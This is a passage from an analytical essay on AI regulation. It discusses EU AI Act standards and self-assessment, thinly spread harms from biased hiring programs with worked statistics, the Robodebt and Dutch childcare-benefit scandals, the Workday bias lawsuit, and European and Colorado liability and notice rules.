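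The public also has trouble finding out who sets the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions (Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025)). According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the group objected that the standards bodies don't have to publish participants' names or meeting minutes, and that the Commission hadn't ensured a balanced mix of interests.

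The Commission had told the group that participants share the minutes and the list of names among themselves, and that data protection and copyright were obstacles to releasing the minutes. The European Ombudsman noted that harmonized standards form part of EU law. The EU's highest court has found an overriding public interest in access to finished standards, but hasn't said whether this extends to the minutes of the meetings where they are drafted.

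The European Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). But two days later she announced that she wants the process to be more open, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The European Commission fairly points out that it requests the standards and that they are reviewed before they take effect. It can also write its own specifications if the standards are inadequate, and developers may comply in some other way. But Kaminski and Selbst expect the standards to become the main way companies comply, because following them is much safer than guessing what "appropriate" means. It would be better for engineers to decide how to measure a gap between groups, and for elected legislators or equality bodies to decide how large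 a gap should require an explanation.

### Should developers check their own programs?

European scholars and activists have strongly criticized the Act for letting most developers of systems that affect people's rights do their own assessments. The EU's data protection regulators asked for outside assessment while legislators were drafting the Act, but didn't get it. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need assessment by a notified body.

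EU product law is generally based on the idea that the manufacturer knows its product best and should therefore assess it. This makes sense for an elevator but less sense for a hiring program, because the developer may know the code very well and still know little about the people who apply to a particular employer.

Another defense is that Europe has long used the same method for toys, machines and medical devices, so companies and officials know how it works. But the Act is more lenient with hiring programs than EU law is with toys. A toymaker has to go to an outside assessor if it hasn't followed standards covering all the relevant dangers. The Act applies a similar rule to biometric systems, but the developer of a hiring program can assess its own program even if no standards exist. Extending the toy rule to hiring programs would be a modest reform and give developers a reason to want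 good standards soon.

The comparison with machines has also become weaker. The Omnibus moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and obliged the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the law on machines by August 2028. This seems sensible, since a machine that crushes a worker's hand is a familiar hazard with its own experts. The EU has no product law for hiring decisions that could take over in the same way.

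Outside assessors can also miss problems. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to hundreds of thousands of women. A German notified body had approved its quality system, and the company hid the silicone when inspectors visited. For the same reason, an assessor of hiring programs would need to run them on test applications as well as read the documents.

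Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues by contrast that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. Both this complaint and the one about self-assessment can be right, because a developer may have to write hundreds of pages of documentation that no outsider reads. This is expensive and protects few applicants. Lawmakers could require less paperwork and more testing.

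### Can a program pass every check and still be unfair?

Suppose a developer tests its program on 10,000 applications, 200 of them from people whose careers were interrupted by illness. The program judges 96 percent of the other 9,800 correctly, but only half of the 200. Its overall accuracy is

(0.96 × 9,800 + 0.5 × 200) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 95 percent.

That looks like an appropriate level of accuracy, although the program is no better than a coin toss for one group.

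The Act partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to look for bias in their data and, where appropriate, to tell employers how well the program works for particular groups. But it doesn't list every group they should check, so a developer could finish its assessment in good faith without ever thinking about illness.

Defenders of the Act can point to several safeguards outside the conformity assessment. The most direct is Article 82, which requires authorities to act against a high-risk system that endangers fundamental rights, even if it complies with the Act.

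Article 77 lets bodies that protect rights, such as national equality bodies, obtain documents about a hiring program without waiting for an applicant to complain. If the documents aren't enough, they can ask for a technical test of the program. Under the Omnibus, they request the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the developer or employer if necessary. This adds a step, but an equality body can still go to the company directly if it has a separate power to do so.

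Equality bodies' power to request documents is probably the Act's best protection against unfair hiring programs, provided they have the staff to use it and a reason to pick one program over another. Until the high-risk rules apply, developers don't have to produce most of these documents, so there may be little to request.

The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 would help more if it covered more employers. Before first using a high-risk system, a deployer it covers must identify the groups the system may affect, the specific harms they face and what it will do if those harms occur, then report the results to the authority. The deployer is well placed to do this because it knows how it will use the system. But the duty mainly covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance.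 A city council that buys the CV-screening program would have to do the assessment, but a supermarket chain with far more applicants would not.

The Omnibus also removed an obstacle to finding bias. Checking for bias against disabled people requires information about applicants' disabilities, and data protection law tightly restricts its use. The new Article 4a lets developers and deployers use this information to detect and correct bias when no other data will do. They must delete it afterward and can't pass it to anyone else, which could make independent audits difficult. The article doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias, so a supermarket can still choose not to check.

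### Models with no single purpose

The product approach is hardest to apply to general-purpose models, because a conformity assessment tests whether a system is fit for its intended purpose and these models have no single purpose. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers later added separate rules for such models.

Those rules don't require a conformity assessment or CE mark. Developers must keep technical documentation and give companies that build on their models the information they need. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. Developers of these models must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

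The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers in place of national authorities. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require changes. This is closer to bank supervision than to toy safety regulation, because one supervisor watches a few large companies and can return to them whenever it has a concern. But the Office has no examiners stationed at the companies, and developers don't need its permission to release a model.

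Developers can show how they meet these duties by following a code of practice. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission hasn't yet requested standards for general-purpose models, and the code doesn't give the presumption of conformity that standards would.

The rules also don't cover some models before release. Kaminski and Selbst note that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market, even though such a model could cause an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

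If the CV-screening company builds its program on someone else's general-purpose model, the program is still a high-risk product and the company is responsible for assessing it. The model's developer has to describe its abilities and limits, but has no specific duty to check how it scores CVs. The screening company must find any bias itself, in a model it didn't train and may not be able to inspect.

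## Why do safety rules miss harms that are spread thin or build up slowly?

A company that sells a CV-screening program could search its records for bias in good faith and find none. A small fault can deny thousands of people an interview and still look like chance in any one employer's files. Safety rules mostly depend on detecting something larger or more sudden, such as an accident or a measurement over the legal limit.

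### Harm to one person, a group or everyone

Smuha sorts AI's harms by whose interest suffers. If a biased face-recognition system leads to discrimination against a person of color, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across the group. Societal harm affects an interest that everyone shares. Even people the system never scans have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

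Her second example is the use of personal data to manipulate voters, which can affect an election even for people who never shared any data. The third is software that helps officials award benefits or detect tax fraud. A wrong decision harms the individual claimant. But if officials can't judge whether the software is right, they can't properly answer for their decisions, which weakens the rule of law even for people who never claim benefits.

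The benefits example suggests that societal harm is not always a sum of individual harms, even though society consists of individuals. If the software had happened to decide every claim correctly, no claimant would have lost anything, but the officials still couldn't have explained or defended their decisions. Someone could count this as a tiny harm to every citizen, but adding up the claimants' losses would still miss it.

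In Smuha's terms, a hiring program that slightly lowers the chances of a whole group does collective harm, and the harm is also diffuse.

### How 5,000 people can lose an interview unnoticed

Suppose many employers use the same hiring program, which passes 20 percent of applicants on to an interview. A fault lowers the rate for one ethnic minority to 19 percent. If 500,000 people from that group apply, the number who lose an interview is

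500,000 × (0.20 − 0.19) = 5,000.

The program passes 95,000 of the group and rejects 405,000. Assume that the fault only removes people who would otherwise have passed. For any one rejected applicant, if nothing else is known about her, the probability that the fault made the difference is

5,000 ÷ 405,000 = 1/81, or about 1.2 percent.

Each of the 405,000 people rejected could reasonably conclude that the fault probably played no part in her rejection, although it did in 5,000 cases.

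Someone could find the fault by comparing the group's pass rate with everyone else's, but pass rates also vary by chance. Statisticians usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. The number of records they need from each group is then roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.19 × 0.81) ÷ (0.20 − 0.19)² ≈ 25,000.

The first bracket reflects the two error rates, the second measures how much pass rates vary by chance, and the last is the size of the gap. Because the gap is squared, halving it quadruples the number of records needed to detect it. The calculation assumes that the two groups are equally qualified.

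A rejected applicant can't detect a small gap in outcomes between racial groups from a single record. Most employers don't have enough records either, judging by data from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that pymetrics handled 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, or about 27,000 per employer. Only about 1,000 of those 27,000 came from people who had told pymetrics they were Black. With 1,000 records from each group, an employer could reliably detect a gap of about five percentage points, but not a gap of one point.

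The vendor, pymetrics, had about 155,000 applications from Black applicants, more than enough to detect the fault. The vendor may therefore be the only one able to detect it, unless a regulator or researcher gets its records. Even pymetrics didn't know the race of about 60 percent of its applicants.

### Gaps below the threshold

A threshold can allow a small gap even when there is enough data to detect it. The one-point gap would pass the American four-fifths rule, since 19 ÷ 20 = 0.95, which is above 0.8. The rule would flag the gap only if the minority's pass rate fell below 16 percent, by which point more than 20,000 people would have lost an interview. Officials need some threshold, because otherwise they would spend their time on chance differences at small employers. But this one depends on the ratio between two pass rates, regardless of how many people the program judges.

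Recent tests suggest that gaps of this size are realistic. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models made-up applicants for about 6,000 real American job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their names were typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, decided differently within 1,396 pairs. It favored the White-sounding name in 953 of them and the Black-sounding name in 443, which makes a gap of

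(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

Every later model showed either no clear gap or one in favor of Black-sounding names, which reached 3 points in one case. Most of the later models also favored women. A bias that changes direction between models is especially hard to find in past records. If an employer used a model that favored one group for a year and then a model that favored the other for a year, the pooled results might show almost no gap, even though each group had spent a year at a disadvantage.

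The result also depends on what testers measure. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work histories. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by about 1 to 3 percent, both when acting as an ordinary recruiter and when acting as a senior HR expert. For GPT-4o-mini in the recruiter's role, the difference was $899. One of the five was a DeepSeek model, although Gao and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model was more likely to advance women to an interview. The two studies may have used different versions, but a test of interview decisions alone could miss a bias in pay.

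Part of the salary gap came from wording, since the male résumés used words like "decisive" and the female ones words like "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues kept the wording identical on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models in the recruiter's role, but in only one of four in the senior expert's role. Both studies show that the models have these tendencies, but neither tested a commercial hiring program, so they don't measure how many real applicants have lost interviews or pay.

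A small percentage of chatbot users can also be a large number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03 percent of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent was about 1.2 million people. A tester who read 1,000 random messages would have had a 74 percent chance of seeing no such signs.

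### The same rejection from many employers

When several employers use the same program to screen applicants, it can also reject the same person again and again. The harm to that person may be severe, but each employer sees only one ordinary rejection.

The pymetrics programs rejected about 42 percent of applications on average. If rejections were independent, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected for all four, and about one in 6,000 of those who applied to ten would have been rejected for all ten. The real figures were 10 percent and 4 percent. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. Some employers also shared exactly the same model, so applying to two of them gave an applicant only one real chance.

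Any sensible hiring method would repeatedly reject some people because they are weaker candidates. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, and found that rejections there were close to independent. But that experiment used applications made to be equally appealing, so it can't show how often different employers would independently reject the same weak candidate. In a more informative simulation, pymetrics ran 939 real applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody in the sample was unsuitable for everything.

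In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the danger of shared programs is overstated. If two employers rank candidates identically, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. Sharing a program doesn't change how many people end up without a job, as long as the number of jobs stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find in one shared program than in the combined results of many.

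A shared hiring program needn't raise unemployment, but it can change who goes without work and for how long. A good applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's program may do well with the next if each program makes its own mistakes, but if all employers share the mistake, she could be out of work for months. A shared program also makes bias easier to find, but only if someone with access to the vendor's records looks for it.

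Auditors need pooled data to find a one-point gap that exists everywhere, and separate data to find a large gap at a few employers. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test because it is above 0.80. When Bommasani and colleagues checked positions separately, about 11 percent of them failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. New York City requires bias audits of hiring programs, but its guidance lets vendors pool data from several employers and doesn't address the gaps that pooling can hide.

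### Slow change without an event

Harm can also build up so gradually that there is never an incident to report. Smuha notes that societal harm often appears long after people start using an AI system, and is less visible than an oil spill or a burning forest.

Loss of skill is a good example. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. It compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after the clinics adopted it. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterward. The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

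The study compared two periods and didn't assign clinics at random, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop. If the AI did cause the drop, the usual tests of a medical device would have missed it, because they measure how well doctors do with the device, and this harm appeared when the AI was switched off. A patient whose doctor missed a growth would have had no reason to suspect the AI, because her doctor hadn't used it during her examination.

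Emotional reliance on a chatbot may also grow gradually, but the evidence about its cause is weaker. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and for different kinds of conversation, over four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. However, participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use, not the reverse. Four weeks is also a short time to study a habit that could last for years.

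### Many systems, each working properly

Several AI products can do harm together even if none of them has a fault. Suppose a firm with 50 junior employees buys ten AI programs, and each saves 2 percent of the juniors' work, or the work of one person. Together they save the work of ten people, so the firm might hire ten fewer graduates. A regulator could examine all ten programs and find nothing to correct, because each does what its maker promised and passes every safety test.

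Something like this may be happening in the American labor market. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies jobs, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. They say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" (quoted in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

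White-collar job losses have been spread so thinly that no single month stands out. According to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), the main white-collar industries had lost an average of 19,000 jobs a month since April 2023, after gaining 49,000 a month in the previous decade. About 32 million people hold these jobs, so the monthly loss is about one job in 1,700. Graduates can't know that they would have gotten a job that an employer never advertised.

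AI is only one possible cause. The researchers also point to higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that the losses began long before AI threatened jobs on a large scale. The 1.5 million figure also depends on assuming that the earlier trend would have continued.

Payroll data give a closer view. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees through June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while in the less exposed ones it grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore at

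0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 81 percent

of the level it would have reached if it had kept pace, a shortfall of 19 percent. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. It came mainly from reduced hiring, and older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Employment fell mostly in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them, which is what one would expect if AI were responsible.

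But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the shortfall, and they found no sign of widespread job losses. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys.

*Governing Hyperobjects* argues that regulators can deal with any particular AI system, but that AI as a whole, like the climate, is too large and spread out for conventional regulation. The paper is right that testing systems one by one will miss their combined effects. But a government can at least measure these effects without testing any AI product, because payroll records can reveal a pattern across thousands of firms.

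### Are the harms real, and do the benefits outweigh them?

The evidence for these harms is strongest in hiring. Controlled tests have shown that changing only a name changes some models' decisions, and the pymetrics records come from real applicants. The claims about emotional reliance are partly speculative, and those about the labor market are more so, because researchers have measured a change but not its cause.

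The benefits of AI can be spread just as thin, and anyone who counts small harms should count small benefits too. If the hiring program saves employers five minutes on each of the 500,000 applications, it saves them about 42,000 hours in total. The 5,000 lost interviews may also go to 5,000 other people, which would leave the total number of interviews unchanged.

A vendor could fix a faulty hiring program instead of withdrawing it, though, and employers would still save the 42,000 hours. Gao and colleagues found no clear race or gender gap in GPT-5.4-mini, so a model can be useful without being biased. An extra interview for one person also doesn't make up for another person losing hers because of her ethnicity.

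It is harder to decide what to do when doctors lose skill by relying on AI. Randomized trials have generally found that doctors detect more growths with AI assistance, so a clinic that stopped using it could do more harm than good. Having doctors practice regularly without the AI might work better.

The objection is strongest for jobs, because a firm gains from an AI program partly by needing fewer people. Smuha defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to someone's interests, and a firm that hires fewer graduates because it has less work for them doesn't usually wrong anyone. Governments may have good reasons to help those graduates, but a product safety regulator would have no defect to fix.

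### Electricity and cars did slow harm too

Wiring codes did nothing about smoke from coal-fired power stations, and the crash standards the United States introduced for cars in the late 1960s did nothing about lead in gasoline. Both sets of rules still saved many lives, so perhaps nobody should expect an AI safety code to deal with slow harms either.

The history is accurate, but it also shows how much harm the omission can do. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that childhood exposure to lead from car exhaust had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, or 824 million points in all. Drivers and children could not have noticed such a loss, nor would crash tests have found it. Legislators eventually passed separate laws on pollution, which Smuha takes as a model for AI.

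The comparison with electricity works well for AI's effect on jobs, which is a side effect of products that work as intended, much as smoke was a side effect of generating power. It works badly for hiring programs because the EU's rules for them are supposed to protect applicants from discrimination, whereas wiring codes were never meant to reduce air pollution. If a hiring program passes its assessment and still unfairly denies 5,000 people an interview, the rules have failed to prevent a harm they were written to prevent.

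## What if the people affected cannot detect or contest the harm?

Safety regulators often learn what to investigate from the people a product has harmed. Owners of Panasonic's toaster ovens reported tripped breakers, patients and doctors report side effects to the FDA, and insurers raise premiums after customers make claims. Inspectors and manufacturers find some faults on their own, but they have less reason to look when nobody complains.

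People complain in large numbers when they can see what a company has done. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received about 3.2 million complaints in 2024. More than 80 percent were about credit reports, which Americans have a right to see and dispute. Credit repair companies probably generate some of these complaints.

New York City requires employers that use hiring software to tell applicants and publish a bias audit. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reported that the city agency in charge of the law had received only two complaints in two years.

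Employers' compliance with the law probably doesn't explain why so few people complained. In 2024, researchers checked 391 employers' websites and found only 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their program, so a missing notice doesn't prove a violation. But an applicant who sees no notice has little reason to complain.

### Seven steps to a remedy

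Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects an applicant. To get a remedy, she has to complete seven steps:

1. Learn that the employer used AI. A rejection email rarely mentions it. Colorado will require notice from January 2027, and the EU's AI Act from December 2027.
2. See that the outcome was wrong. She doesn't know who else applied or how the program scored them. Rights to an explanation help a little. American lenders already have to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but employers generally don't have to explain why they rejected someone.
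3. Link the outcome to the program. A recruiter may have read her application too. Colorado will require employers to describe the program's role in the decision.
4. Find out who is responsible. The employer, the vendor and the developer of the underlying model may all blame one another, and they may be in different countries. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds it legally unsettled whether a foreign developer is responsible when a local company builds a harmful product on its model. Connecticut has closed off one excuse. Since October 2026, Mills reports, employers there can't use AI as a defense against discrimination claims.
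5. Get evidence. The employer and vendor hold the records and may call them trade secrets. A court can order them to hand over documents, but usually only after she has sued.
6. Afford a claim. A lawyer could easily cost more than the interview was worth. American discrimination law helps by usually making an employer that loses pay the applicant's legal fees.
7. Win. She has to prove that the program caused her loss, and that the loss is one the law recognizes. In 2021 the US Supreme Court considered 8,185 people whose credit files wrongly marked them as possible matches to a list of terrorists and other criminals. It ruled that 6,332 of them couldn't claim damages in federal court, because nobody had shown that the credit bureau sent their reports to a lender or other business.

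Even if 70 percent of people got past each step, the share who obtained a remedy would be only

0.7⁷ ≈ 8 percent.

### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

In two of the best-known failures of automated government, the victims got past the first difficulties easily, because the government sent them a bill.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had received too much in welfare benefits. It took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her average income was

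(13 × A$2,000) ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

The scheme would count A$1,000 of income for each fortnight in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing, and ask her to repay benefits. To prove it wrong, she might have to find payslips from years earlier. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, but it handled more cases than officials could have checked by hand.

Robodebt ran from 2015 to November 2019 and unlawfully claimed about A$1.8 billion from more than 430,000 people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging had no proper legal basis. People complained publicly from late 2016, and in March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor applied his reasoning to anyone else. Because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other people couldn't learn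 from a successful appeal, which helped only the person who brought it.

The correction came from a test case. In an earlier case, the government had canceled a woman's debt before the court could rule. Lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. It later refunded hundreds of millions of dollars to others, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

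In the Netherlands, the tax agency told parents to repay their entire childcare benefit after accusing them of fraud or finding small mistakes in their paperwork. At least 26,000 parents received these demands between about 2005 and 2019, often for tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, the agency used a program to pick out applications for officials to check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the program used foreign nationality as a risk factor and didn't show officials why it had picked an application.

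The lawyer Eva González Pérez began fighting the agency in 2014 on behalf of parents who used the same childcare business. The national ombudsman criticized the agency's treatment of 232 families in 2017. But the country's highest administrative court allowed the agency to demand full repayment until October 2019. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two persistent members of parliament did more to force a correction than the courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

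Much of the damage came from a harsh repayment rule and the harsh way officials applied it, so a perfect program would not have prevented the scandal. The parents couldn't have told from their letters that nationality affected the program's choices. The Dutch data protection authority, which could demand the agency's records, found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

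### Was Derek Mobley screened out by software?

A rejected job applicant has much less evidence than someone with a bill. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). One clue was that an employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

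In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday might have acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join it as a group, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

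Workday has now asked the judge to break up the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company told the court on November 10 that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. Workday also says that customers choose whether to turn these features on, and that it made none of the hiring decisions. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, applicants would have to pursue their claims individually, and few could afford to.

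No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated, so nobody can say yet whether it did any harm, or for how long. Workday points out that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This might help Workday in court, but it also means that an applicant can't tell from the result whether AI scored her.

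The lawsuit gave the plaintiffs' expert access to company data, but Workday says the data contains no ages, so the expert couldn't analyze age discrimination. If that is right, even a court order may not produce the evidence an age discrimination claim needs.

### More likely than not

A person who sues for damages normally has to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused her loss, meaning that the probability is above 50 percent. If she has only statistics, the probability that a fault caused her loss is

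(rate with the fault − rate without it) ÷ rate with the fault.

The probability that a fault caused a particular person's harm exceeds one half only if the fault more than doubles the rate of that harm. For the drug that raised the share of patients who had a heart attack from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, the probability that it caused any particular patient's heart attack is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. The drug caused a third of the heart attacks among its users, but none of those patients could win a lawsuit on statistics alone.

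For hiring programs the rule is even harder to satisfy. If a fault raises a minority's rejection rate from 80 to 81 percent, the probability that it affected any one rejected applicant is only about 1.2 percent. A much worse fault would still not be enough. If the program rejected every applicant from the minority, the probability would be

(100 − 80) ÷ 100 = 20 percent.

If a hiring program would reject most applicants even without a fault, no fault can double the rejection rate. An applicant then needs other evidence that a fault caused her rejection, such as proof that she was better qualified than the people who got interviews.

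Discrimination law partly gets around this problem, because statistics about a group can be enough to make an employer justify its method. But somebody still has to obtain the statistics, and a court may need more evidence before it awards money to a particular person.

Another solution is to pay people in proportion to the probability that the fault harmed them. If an interview is worth $1,000 and the fault affected one rejected applicant in 81, each of the 405,000 rejected applicants would get about $12. The company would pay a total of $5 million, equal to the harm it did. But nobody would sue for $12. Tran suggests looking at pooled compensation, as in programs for people injured by vaccines. A fund could make small payments more cheaply than a court, but it couldn't begin until someone had found and measured the fault.

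### What European law offers

The AI Act gives people two rights. The first, in Article 85, lets anyone who has reason to think a company has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority has to take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't entitle the person to a decision on it.

Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation if a high-risk AI system contributed to a decision that seriously affected her. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right will matter little for hiring until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, and it probably won't apply to older systems that are exempt from those rules.

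An explanation also covers only one decision. An employer might truthfully tell an applicant that the program gave her a low score for lack of recent experience. She still wouldn't know that the program passes 19 percent of people like her and 20 percent of everyone else.

European data protection law goes further in some ways, since it lets people sue a company and claim damages. But its special protections against automated decisions apply only when no person has a meaningful role. The EU's highest court has read these protections fairly broadly, deciding in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

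The EU has also revised its rules on defective products, which date from 1985 (European Commission's *Liability for defective products*). Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

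The directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets, once a claimant has shown that her case is plausible. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The court then presumes that point, and the company can try to disprove it.

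These rules would help a patient injured by a faulty medical program but not a rejected job applicant, because the directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

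The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, could have covered some discrimination claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken certain duties, courts could also have presumed that this influenced its AI system's output. But the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused her loss, which someone with a 1.2 percent probability of having been affected could not have done.

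The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules. One Green member compared AI to a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The Act does set many rules for developers, but it doesn't provide compensation. The charger is also a poor comparison for hiring, because the owner of a charger knows that it exploded, while a job applicant may not know that an AI system has harmed them.

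*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses how to divide responsibility among the companies that build and use a system. A new liability law could settle this in advance, so an applicant wouldn't have to. It would do less to help applicants with earlier steps, such as learning that a program was involved.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower act on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, housing, lending and insurance. The new duties begin on January 1, 2027.

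Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an employer must give notice if it uses a program that materially influences a decision, although a prominent public notice is enough. If the employer rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to describe the program's role in plain language. The applicant can ask for the program's name and developer, correct false personal information, and request a review by a trained person who can change the decision.

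This would take many applicants through the first steps, which is a real improvement. But the employer has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which may mean very little for a job with 5,000 applicants. The employer can also withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant it is doing so. An applicant can correct a wrong date on her résumé, but the act doesn't require anyone to correct a score or a prediction.

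According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the act doesn't create a new right to sue. It does set out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in cases under existing discrimination law. The attorney general enforces the rest. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking the company to court.

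The attorney general's office has told businesses that it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding and leaves companies unsure what to prepare for. Applicants have a different reason to worry, because the initial focus would leave out a program that unintentionally lowers a group's chances by one percentage point without anyone noticing.

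Enforcement may not start on time. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the state had suspended enforcement because the AI company xAI had sued over the earlier law. In November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still advised companies to prepare for January 1.

California's new rules start on the same day but cover only programs that make decisions without meaningful human involvement. Companies must generally let people opt out or appeal to a person. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring programs that only assess ability and do not unlawfully discriminate. An applicant may therefore lose these protections on the ground that the program does not unlawfully discriminate, even though she cannot check this.

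### Do people use their right to appeal?

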